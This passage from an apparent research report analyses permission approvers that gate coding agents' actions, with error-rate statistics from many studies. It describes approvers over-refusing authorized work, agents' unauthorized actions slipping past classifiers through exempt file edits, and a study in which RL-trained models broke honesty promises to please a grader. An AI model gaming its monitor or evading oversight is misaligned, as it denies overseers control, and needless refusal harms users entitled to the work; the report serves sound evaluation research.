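Raising the threshold τ makes the model ask more often, without retraining. At τ = 0.68, it asked first on 5.1% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. The sum of these two error rates was lowest at a threshold of 0.38 for a customer-support ticketing system and 0.78 for a password manager.

Chen and colleagues used 9,203 labeled steps, about 7,800 to train the model and the rest to test it. The steps came from agents working in real business applications and from existing safety tests. Two language models labeled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements. The trained model chose the right answer 91% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of 18 models without this training. That comparison favors the trained model, since it had learned the researchers' labeling rules. On an email system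 that was not in its training data, its accuracy fell to 85%, and it asked unnecessarily before 16.5% of the actions it should have executed.

This is the closest published example of an approver trained to hold back when unsure, but it holds back by asking the user. If nobody is there to answer, asking has the same effect as refusing, so a higher threshold makes the approver lean toward refusal. When someone is there, asking can be better than refusing because the user can resolve the doubt. Using a threshold requires access to the model's probabilities. Chen and colleagues could not adjust the commercial models this way because the providers did not expose those probabilities.

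A designer also needs a rule for when the approver gives no usable answer. Refusing is the cautious default, and auto mode does this, but it can make a broken approver look strict. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested guard models on 160 requests, half authorized and half not. When they asked one small model for a structured explanation with its verdict, no unauthorized requests went through, but only 10 of the 80 authorized ones did. The model had correctly denied only 22 of the unauthorized requests, and the other 58 were blocked because its answers were badly formatted. When the model was forced to use the right format, still no unauthorized requests went through, and 71 authorized ones did.

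An approval process can also have just one stage that leans toward refusal. In auto mode, the first stage is a strict filter, but the second stage can overturn its decisions. To make the whole process lean toward refusal, a designer could give the second stage a similar instruction or require both stages to approve.

Requiring two reviewers to approve each request can block many authorized requests if one reviewer is much less accurate. Jing and colleagues tested this on 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control policies, for which software had already determined the correct answers. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. Adding a second reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, removed the wrong approval but vetoed 171 authorized requests. A second reviewer that refuses only when it has a specific reason would block fewer authorized requests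 than one that often misunderstands the policy.

### Training a lean into the model

A designer can also build the lean into the model's training. For each example, the model produces a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for how likely the action is to be dangerous. A formula called a loss function then measures how far the score was from the right answer, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. To make misses count $w$ times as heavily as wrong denials, the designer multiplies the loss on dangerous examples by $w$:

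$$\text{loss} = -\,w\,y\log s - (1-y)\log(1-s)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a dangerous action and 0 for a safe one, so only one of the two terms applies to any example. Now take a group of actions that look alike to the model, and suppose that a fraction $p$ of them are dangerous. The score that gives the lowest average loss for this group is

$$s = \frac{wp}{wp + (1-p)}$$

With $w = 1$, the best score is simply $p$, the true chance of danger. A larger $w$ pushes the score above the true chance. If the approver denies every action that scores above one half, it denies whenever $wp$ is larger than $1-p$, which is the same as

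$$p > \frac{1}{1+w}$$

With $w = 19$, the approver denies any action with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. At exactly 5%, the two sides are equal, since 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

A designer can get the same decisions by training with no extra weight and denying whenever the score exceeds 5%. This requires well-calibrated scores, meaning that about 5% of the actions scored at 5% are dangerous. Using the threshold to make the approver lean toward refusal is usually better, because an operator can change it quickly and use different values for a test server and a payroll system. Changing a lean that comes from training means retraining the model, unless the model also produces scores that the operator can adjust.

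A designer who applies the lean toward refusal twice, once in training and again in the denial threshold, can make an approver far stricter than intended. If the designer weights dangerous examples 19 times as heavily as safe ones in training ($w = 19$) and then also denies any action that scores above 5%, the approver will refuse actions with only about a 0.3% chance of being dangerous.

The mix of training examples can also make an approver lean toward refusal. Developers often include many dangerous actions in the training data because such actions are rare in practice. If dangerous actions make up half of the training data but only 1% of real requests, and the two sets are otherwise similar, a request scored as 50% likely to be dangerous has only a 1% chance of being dangerous. This produces the same lean as $w = 99$, even with no deliberate weighting. To avoid it, the developer has to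 recalibrate the scores on a realistic mix of requests.

Experiments with a guard model called StepGuard show how much training can change a model's tendency to refuse. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model on 3,000 demonstrations, after which it refused too often. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for judging examples correctly. The table shows the error rates for four versions, calculated from the accuracies they report.

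| Training | Safe cases judged unsafe | Unsafe cases judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30.7% | 8.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, without balancing | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, with adaptive weights | 21.6% | 13.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, with safe cases weighted three times as heavily | 14.6% | 22.5% |

The two error rates add up to 35 to 40 points in every row, so the versions differ mostly in how much of one error they trade for the other. During training, the adaptive method gives more weight to whichever kind of case the model is currently judging less accurately. Zheng and colleagues used it to reduce overblocking, but a designer could set the method's target for the gap between the two accuracies to favor catching unsafe actions.

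Zheng and colleagues also used two of these versions to guard a working agent on AgentDojo, a test of resistance to prompt injection. With the version trained without balancing, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 85.3% of its ordinary tasks. With the adaptive version, 1.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90.7% of those tasks. In this test, the stricter guard stopped only a few more attacks, while the agent's task completion rate was about five percentage points lower.

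Other developers have leaned in both directions. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial guard for conversations whose corrective training penalizes misses more heavily than false alarms. When training a code-review model, OpenAI accepted somewhat more missed bugs to avoid false alarms, because it expected people to bypass a noisy reviewer. However, a code reviewer only comments on a change, while an approver can stop an action before it does harm.

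### Why the training data needs matched examples

Giving more weight to misses doesn't teach a model what makes an action unauthorized. If most deletions in its training data are dangerous, the model can score well by refusing anything that mentions deletion. A heavy weight makes this worse, because an alarming word only has to raise the estimated danger above a few percent to cause a denial.

Language models already show something like this problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined how models respond to requests for help defending computer systems. Words associated with attacks nearly tripled the refusal rate. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorization, but 13.7% when the same tasks were reworded to leave it out. These models were answering questions, not reviewing an agent's actions, but an approver with the same tendency would refuse people for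 giving it the information it needs.

The remedy is to train the model on authorized and unauthorized versions of the same operation. For the branch deletion, the user in one example would ask the agent to delete two named branches from the team's server, and in the other would ask it only to "clean up old branches". The agent's command would be identical in both, so the model could not judge both correctly without learning to use the user's words.

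Chen and colleagues included training examples in which a note about the user's preferences could change the right answer. For example, a cautious user might want to confirm a routine change that another would approve in advance. When they retrained the model without the 1,535 examples that contained such notes, its accuracy on cases with notes fell from 87.5% to 74.3%. Its accuracy on cases without notes fell by less than two points, so having fewer training examples overall probably doesn't explain the larger drop.

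Zheng and colleagues generated sessions that were identical up to a risky step, after which the agent took the dangerous action, declined it, or found a safe way to carry on. They also added harmless sessions that used the same tools, so that the model couldn't use a tool's name as a sign of danger. Adding these sessions raised the model's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, from 69.2 to 75.2 on one test.

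Matched examples are just as useful for testing. Jing and colleagues placed each of 50 operations in four situations, two authorized and two not. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has permission to issue refunds but forbidden after a manager withdraws that permission. An approver that always refuses or always approves gets half of these cases wrong. An unauthorized refund doesn't look like harmful content, and a guard designed to detect such content approved 72 of the 80 unauthorized requests in the main test, along with all 80 authorized ones.

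Special training isn't always necessary. Two of the eight systems that Jing and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 requests correctly when given only the policy and the evidence. But GPT-OSS Safeguard also wrongly vetoed many requests in the access-control test, so a perfect score on one set of matched examples doesn't guarantee good judgment elsewhere.

A model can correctly refuse a request for the wrong reason. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect limits on authorization, includes an audit of 500 correct refusals. An AI judge found that 71.8% were based on the authorization evidence, while 10% were based on something unrelated, such as a content policy or a mistaken claim that a file didn't exist. The remaining 18.2% were ambiguous, perhaps partly because the judge read shortened versions of the refusals. A model that refuses for an unrelated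 reason may approve an unauthorized request when that reason is absent.

### Training the agent against its approver

If an approver refuses often, a developer may want to train the agent to make requests that the approver will accept. The obvious method is to reward the agent for approvals or penalize it for denials. The agent might then learn to stay within what the user authorized, or it might learn what the approver tends to approve. Both lead to the same behavior when the approver is right, but when the approver makes mistakes, the reward favors exploiting them.

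Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found evidence that reinforcement learning can have this kind of effect. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

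Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The later model was therefore much more likely to do what it believed the grader would reward, even against its developer's wishes.

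Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a kind of grader, and an approver fits that description. But their experiment involved no permission requests, and the models hadn't received the safety training that released models get. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to whoever scores it, but not how often an agent would learn to exploit an approver.

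A denial-biased approver could make such training riskier. It refuses some authorized actions, so the agent would lose reward for some proper requests and might learn to avoid asking. The agent could then do more inside the sandbox, where the approver doesn't review its work, or leave legitimate tasks unfinished. A rising approval rate would also be hard to interpret, because the agent could be proposing better actions or could have learned which bad ones get through.

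Developers can instead train the agent to need fewer approvals. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes training an agent to propose fewer unnecessary actions that require high authority. It also cites another method, ToolPrivBench, which reduced needless use of powerful tools while preserving the agent's general ability to use tools. Developers can judge whether a task needed a privileged action without using the approver's verdicts as a reward, so that the approver remains an independent check on whether the training worked.

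## Measuring how often the approver is wrong

A developer can safely test an approver by giving it recorded or invented requests and comparing its verdicts with the right answers, because none of the actions has to run. The miss rate is the share of dangerous or unauthorized actions that the approver allows, and the wrong-denial rate is the share of safe, authorized actions that it denies. Neither rate means much alone, since an approver that denies everything has a miss rate of zero.

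Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from under 6% to 81%, mainly because the tests used different requests and different definitions of authorization.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode on three sets of actions. It estimated wrong denials from 10,000 real tool calls in its employees' sessions. It estimated wrong approvals from 52 real overeager actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged later, and from 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

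| Version of the approver | Wrong denials on real calls | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full two-stage classifier | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The strict first stage alone would have wrongly denied about 850 of the 10,000 calls, compared with about 40 (0.4%) for the full classifier. The 0.4% figure is fairly precise because the sample is so large. Its 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from 0.3% to 0.5%.

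The miss rates on real overeager actions are much less certain. If 17% means 9 of 52, the confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of actions (3 of 52 is 5.8% and 4 is 7.7%), so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Either way, the measured benefit of the stricter version on real overeager actions is a difference of five or six actions. The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so the direction of the benefit is not in doubt, but its size could be quite different in another sample.

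The 52 actions are also ones that somebody noticed. If people and the classifier tend to overlook the same subtle actions, the true miss rate is higher than the measured one.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, a user's instruction to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't mention a force push, but the classifier could take it as permission for one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. To prevent these misses, a stricter approver would have to require stronger evidence of consent, because the classifier had already identified the danger in them.

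Trębacz and colleagues report OpenAI's figures for Auto-review. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, so it wrongly denied 0.9% if all those users were right. It denied 90.3% of invented overeager actions and missed the other 9.7%. On invented prompt injections, it denied 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the additional actions it allowed weren't serious enough to deny.

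OpenAI gave no sample sizes. With about 100 overeager cases, the confidence interval around the 90.3% would be 83% to 95%, and with 1,000 it would be 88% to 92%. A 9.7% miss rate on invented cases also doesn't show that OpenAI's approver is better than one that missed 17% of real cases. Both companies tested their own products and had a commercial interest in good results, but they also had access to real sessions, which outside researchers rarely get.

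### How approvers compare with people

For its August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a specially built coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

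The testers denied 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode denied 937 (89%). The testers also became less careful during a session, denying about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

The classifier denied 800 commands a tester approved, and testers denied only 6 that the classifier approved. These counts imply that testers caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the classifier caught. So a person clicking through prompts as these testers did would add very little as a second check.

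The comparison may be unfair to people working on their own projects, because the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Anthropic also did not report how often the approver in the experiment wrongly denied requests, even though an approver that denied everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic paid for the study and used it to justify changing the default.

Evidence from real work points the same way but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and a model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

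Users choose their own permission mode, however, and some may choose manual approval because their work is riskier. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the monitoring flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode falls even though no harm has been prevented. Anthropic didn't publish the counts.

Two outside companies also ran tests with Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injections. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the approver had almost no attacks left to stop. The comparison is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6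 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review. A test of an approver needs such a baseline, because otherwise attacks that the agent would have resisted anyway are counted as the approver's successes.

The software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that auto mode was better than constant prompts. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results.

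### An independent test with ambiguous requests

The first independent test of auto mode gave much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) designed AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. They work at universities in Hong Kong and Zurich and had no competing product in the test, though a new benchmark attracts more attention if it exposes failures.

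The researchers deliberately made many requests vague. One request names the exact job to cancel, while another mentions only stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers. A fixed rule for each request determines which targets the agent may touch. An AI model compared the agent's actions with these rules, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

Agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unauthorized. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0% (interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

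Part of the problem was that the classifier never checked 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%), because auto mode exempts file edits inside the project folder. In this test, some of those files recorded which jobs and stored objects existed, so editing them had the same effect as running a command. Agents often edited the files because they couldn't find the expected command-line tool, not because they were trying to avoid the classifier.

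If a share $u$ of unauthorized actions never reaches the approver, and the approver misses a share $m$ of the rest, then

$$\text{overall miss rate} = u + (1-u)\,m$$

Here 51 of the 142 unauthorized actions skipped the classifier, so $u$ was 35.9%. The overall miss rate would have been 35.9% even if the classifier had denied every action it received.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did see. It missed 64 of 91 unauthorized actions (70.3%) and wrongly denied 22 of 69 authorized ones (31.9%). It denied both kinds of action at almost the same rate, about 30%, so its verdicts were no better than chance by the benchmark's rules.

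Making such an approver stricter stops slightly more bad actions but greatly increases wrong denials. Auto mode was stricter when a request concerned production systems or other high-impact targets. Its miss rate was 74.7% for those requests, compared with 88.1% for low-impact targets, but its wrong-denial rate was 34.8%, compared with 9.2%.

### Why the results differ so much

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate directly with Anthropic's 17%, because their requests were designed to be hard. The mix of requests can change the miss rate substantially. Suppose an approver misses 5% of dangerous actions when the user's request is clear and 80% when it is ambiguous. It would miss 17% overall if 16% of dangerous actions followed ambiguous requests, but 80% in a test where all of them did.

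The results also depend on who decides what the user authorized. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports AmPermBench miss rates of 54% for a newer version of Claude Code, 93% for a newer version of Codex and 80% for Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. Codex normally runs commands inside its sandbox without review, but the researchers set it to review them for this test.

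Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's earlier commands. In one task, for example, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, but the benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own files. Nobody had told the agent or the approver about this restriction.

Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request and had the approvers judge the same actions again. The table compares the results with a repeat run on the original requests.

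| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | Wrong denials, original request | Wrong denials, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the rule reduced both errors and improved the agents' behavior. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. These are best-case results, because the researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answers, and real users rarely describe their wishes so completely.

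Some of the remaining misses support using a stricter approver. In one run with the rules stated, the Codex reviewer rated 76 of 84 unauthorized actions as poorly authorized but approved 16 of those 76, usually because the likely damage seemed small or reversible. A rule that denies any action rated poorly authorized would have stopped all 16.

A more powerful model did not make up for the missing information. With a stronger reviewer, Codex missed 82 of the 84 unauthorized actions, compared with 77 before. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Code's usual classifier model, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but Opus had refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a denial. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the switch to Opus raised wrong denials from 23 to 134.

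### Labeling the test requests

An organization that wants to know how an approver will perform on its own work has to build a test from its own requests. Its log of past approvals is not a reliable set of right answers, because an approval is weak evidence that the person understood the command. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them. The paid testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

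A test that treats users' approvals as the right answers can count correct denials as mistakes. Suppose that 1% of requests are dangerous and that users approve 86% of those, along with every safe request. Dangerous requests then make up about 0.9% of everything users approved. A perfect approver would deny all of them, and the test would record a wrong-denial rate of about 0.9%. That rate happens to match the one implied by OpenAI's figures, so those figures can't show how many of Auto-review's denials were wrong.

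Reviewers should label a random sample of real requests, seeing the whole session but not the approver's verdict. At least two should judge each request independently. In the benchmark by Jing and colleagues, three security experts agreed on 186 of 200 cases, and discussion of the other 14 overturned three majority verdicts. If people who know the policy can't agree on a request, the policy probably needs clarifying before anyone blames the approver.

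AI models can label far more cases than people can. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) had GPT-6 write and label 2,643 tool calls, and Claude Opus 5.5 relabeled them without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of labels. But models tend to share mistakes, so people should still check a sample, including cases where the models agree.

### Pairing authorized and unauthorized requests

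A random sample of real requests will contain few dangerous actions, and these may differ superficially from the safe ones. Testers should therefore add matched pairs of authorized and unauthorized requests, like those of Jing and colleagues.

*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) gives credit for a pair only if the prohibited action is stopped and the authorized one is completed. This is stricter than scoring each case separately. An approver that always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that decides by coin toss gets a quarter of them right on average.

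The approver must see whatever makes the two cases in a pair different. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) points out that a test that shows only the request can't measure judgment about authorization. *Same Action, Different Justification* describes the same problem with delegated authority. Models that saw only the final action got almost none of the pairs right when the answer depended on what had been delegated.

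Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested how an approver performs without the fact that determines whether a command is safe. They built 102 pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair had the same request and command and differed only in the tool that the command ran, which in one version also deleted or overwrote a protected file. With an OpenAI model as its classifier, auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe versions, and 62.7% of the dangerous versions ended in harm.

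The researchers then tried their own approver, which read the whole session. It reduced harm to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks but blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. When it also received a report of the command's effects in a reversible trial run, harm fell to 7.8% and wrong denials to 1.0%. Wu and colleagues designed both the system and the pairs, so the test may favor their approach. Still, if an approver gives both halves of a pair the same verdict, testers should check whether it had enough information to distinguish them before making it stricter.

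### Counting what the approver never sees

Testers also need a log of every action that changes something, including actions that never reach the approver. Without it, they can measure $m$ but not $u$. The choice of denominator changes how strict an approver looks. The seven denials in OpenAI's internal snapshot were about 1% of reviewed requests but 0.07% of all actions.

An evaluation of an approver that checks many rules should count wrongly denied actions as well as errors per rule. Beno, whose company makes a policy engine for coding agents, tested models against 23 rules that can block an action or send it to the user. The model Jev 1.14 wrongly applied a rule only 2.5% of the time, but these errors would have interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. After Beno added examples and counterexamples to the rules, the share of harmless actions interrupted fell to 4.8%, and the share of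 real violations detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%.

### How many test cases are enough

To estimate a miss rate of about $p$ to within a margin of $d$ either way, with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

dangerous actions. If the expected miss rate is 17%, a margin of five percentage points requires 217, about four times as many as Anthropic had. A margin of two points requires about 1,360.

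A tester who only wants to show that the miss rate is below some limit can use fewer cases. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 5%, this chance drops below 5% at 59 cases, so 59 dangerous actions without a miss are good evidence that the rate is under 5%. Showing that it is under 1% takes 299. If the approver misses one action, the tester needs 93 cases for the 5% limit and 473 for the 1% limit.

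The same arithmetic applies to wrong denials. In *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security system for agents blocked none of 50 legitimate actions at its default setting and 18 at its strictest. The strictest setting clearly blocks more legitimate actions, but the default setting's true rate of wrong denials could still be almost 6%.

Real dangerous actions are hard to collect. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a tester would have to label about 217,000 requests to find 217 dangerous ones. Most testers therefore invent cases. They should report results on invented cases separately from results on real actions, because the invented ones may be easier to judge.

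Near-copies of one scenario also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases. If cases come in groups of $k$ and the correlation between errors within a group is $\rho$, then $n$ cases are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, 200 cases are worth only 80.

An approver can also give different verdicts on the same case. Yang and colleagues put the same 24 unauthorized actions to Claude Code's approver three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A single run could have produced a miss rate as low as 42% or as high as 67%, so testers should repeat each case and report the spread.

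Developers who adjust an approver after seeing its mistakes need fresh cases for the final test. Beno set aside 44 of 106 groups of related scenarios before running any model, and later wrote 16 new groups as a further check.

The approver needs to be tested again after every change, and a better total can hide new failures. When Jing and colleagues changed one model's output format, it allowed 13 authorized requests it had previously blocked, but it blocked two it had previously allowed, a delegated refund and a clinical handoff. They recommend choosing a set of essential authorized requests in advance and rejecting any change that blocks one of them, however many others it fixes.

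## What wrong denials cost

Suppose the developer in the running example did want those branches deleted from the team's server, and the approver refuses. If the developer is at the keyboard, the agent can ask them, which takes a minute. If not, the work may wait until they return. The agent may also spend money looking for another permitted way to do the job, or finish the rest of the task and leave the branches in place. So a wrong denial can cause a failed task, extra computing, a delay or an interruption, and often more than one of these.

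The number of wrong denials depends on the approver's error rate and how many requests the agent makes. At the rates Anthropic measured, an agent making 200 tool calls would get, on average, fewer than one wrong denial in auto mode, but 17 if the strict filter decided alone.

Few studies measure the harm from wrong denials separately. Most measure what happens when something blocks an agent, whether or not the block was right.

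### The price of blocking an agent

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested 12 coding agents, each a model plus the software that runs it, on 89 command-line tasks. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, repeats every task three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent has administrator rights, an open network and permission to write anywhere. The second level removes only the administrator rights. The third also restricts the agent to a fixed list of internet domains and lets it write to only a few folders. The operating system enforces these limits, and the agent learns of each one only through an ordinary error message.

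All these denials were correct under a fixed policy, and no approver judged the requests. The results therefore show how much blocking hurts an agent's performance, not how often approvers make mistakes. They are still relevant because an agent that is wrongly refused a safe action also has to find another way or fail.

Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose, by 16% to 167%. The table shows the agents at these extremes, plus the one whose cost per solved task rose least. The last column, calculated from the published figures, combines the two losses by dividing total spending by the number of tasks solved.

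| Agent's model | Success, unrestricted | Success, strictest policy | Rise in cost per task | Rise in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 82.0% | 74.9% | 167% | 193% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 73.4% | 55.1% | 21% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 71.9% | 53.9% | 16% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 79.0% | 67.8% | 19% | 38% |

Some of the loss was unavoidable. Seven tasks became impossible, mostly because their instructions required the agent to write to a protected folder. On the other 82, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points, depending on the agent, and the average fell by 7.4 points, from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of those points, and the much longer list of network and file restrictions added only 1.8.

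Restrictions lowered success and raised costs much more when they blocked the usual way of doing a job. For 50 of the 82 tasks, the benchmark's own reference solution still worked under the strictest policy, and success fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%, while costs rose by about 14%. For the other 32, the researchers had to write a new solution that obeyed the policy. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and costs were about 2.6 times as high. An organization could estimate an approver's effect in a similar way, by checking before deployment whether it would refuse any step in the organization's routine jobs.

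The agents rarely gave up when blocked. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Even successful runs took 13% more time and used 26% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

To find the source of the extra cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran the GPT-5.6 Luna agent 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strictest policy. The policy roughly tripled the median cost on both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Almost all the extra cost came from building permitted substitutes, such as compiling a tool from source code when the agent couldn't install it. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so most runs on the second task cost far more than before and still produced nothing usable.

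Complete records of blocked actions exist for 2,051 of the runs under the strictest policy. The system blocked at least one action in 675 of these runs, about a third, and issued 5,800 denials in all, 5,250 of them for network access. Runs with at least one network denial had 10.5 on average, and about 62% of network denials were repeat attempts to reach a destination already blocked in that run. Some of these repeats were automatic, because software installers often retry a failed download without the agent deciding to. By contrast, the researchers found no repeat attempts after denials involving protected files or administrator rights, which produce errors that look final. Agents might likewise waste less effort if an approver's denials made clear that retrying the same action won't work.

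### The cost of checking every action

An approver uses compute even when it approves a request. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, acting as customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. The test, τ-bench, gives an agent a written policy, a simulated customer and a database, and counts a task as successful if the database ends up in the right state.

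Over 2,970 runs, the researchers compared an agent working alone with two versions that added a planning step and a verifier. The verifier checked every action before it ran, and in one version its instructions included the company's rules. The same model planned, acted and verified. When the verifier rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try again, but after three rejections its last proposal ran anyway.

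The verifier intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking proposals, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Token use was 2.0 to 2.8 times that of the agent alone, but task success changed little. With the rules in the verifier's instructions, GPT-OSS-20B's success rate went from 22.7% to 23.3% on airline tasks and from 21.2% to 21.5% on retail tasks. GLM-4-9B's went from 28.7% to 25.3% on airline tasks and from 4.9% to 5.5% on retail tasks. Sah and colleagues report that agents recovered from a blocked action at best about 21% of the time, and almost never on the harder retail tasks.

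Those low recovery rates reflect the agents' general weakness more than the effect of the denials. Runs in which the verifier rejected something succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejections or tool errors, so the models failed at most tasks either way. Runs with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded only 7.7% of the time. A denial may therefore do the most damage to an agent already in trouble, though harder tasks could also cause both the rejections and the errors.

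The 94% figure also calls for caution, because nearly every retail task that GPT-OSS-20B completed still contained a violation, usually made-up customer or order details. The verifier probably missed a kind of violation that the researchers' later audit counted.

Denials account for only part of the rise in token use, which also includes the planning step and a check on every action. Approvers in real products review far fewer actions (about 7% in OpenAI's internal snapshot), so their overhead should be much smaller.

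### When a gate raises task success

A denial can also save a task. If an airline agent cancels a booking against the rules, the database ends up wrong and the task fails. Blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this with four gates written in ordinary code. Each gate reads the booking database before a change and refuses the change if it breaks a particular rule. With GPT-4o mini, an older, inexpensive model, as the agent, success on 50 airline tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The share of tasks the agent solved on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate refused a change. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. A second round with 15 runs per task produced almost exactly the same overall gain.

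The gates differed greatly in accuracy. The cancellation gate made 161 refusals, all correct, and Reddy and colleagues credit it with nearly all of the gain. The baggage gate made 42 refusals, 40 of them wrong. Across the five gates that the researchers audited, including one they left out of the final set, 63 of 320 refusals were wrong. The gates helped overall because the most active one was accurate and stopped a common mistake. But the researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. The explanation each gate gave the agent may also have helped, separately from the refusal.

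Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with the rules that NOMOS generated from written policies. Airline success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although the gain was statistically clear only when they required success on two, three or four attempts at the same task. The agent made about a third as many changes to the database as before and still did at least as well. Retail success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could be chance. Reddy and colleagues found no gain in retail either. They point out that the retailer's own software already rejects many forbidden changes, so a gate can add little.

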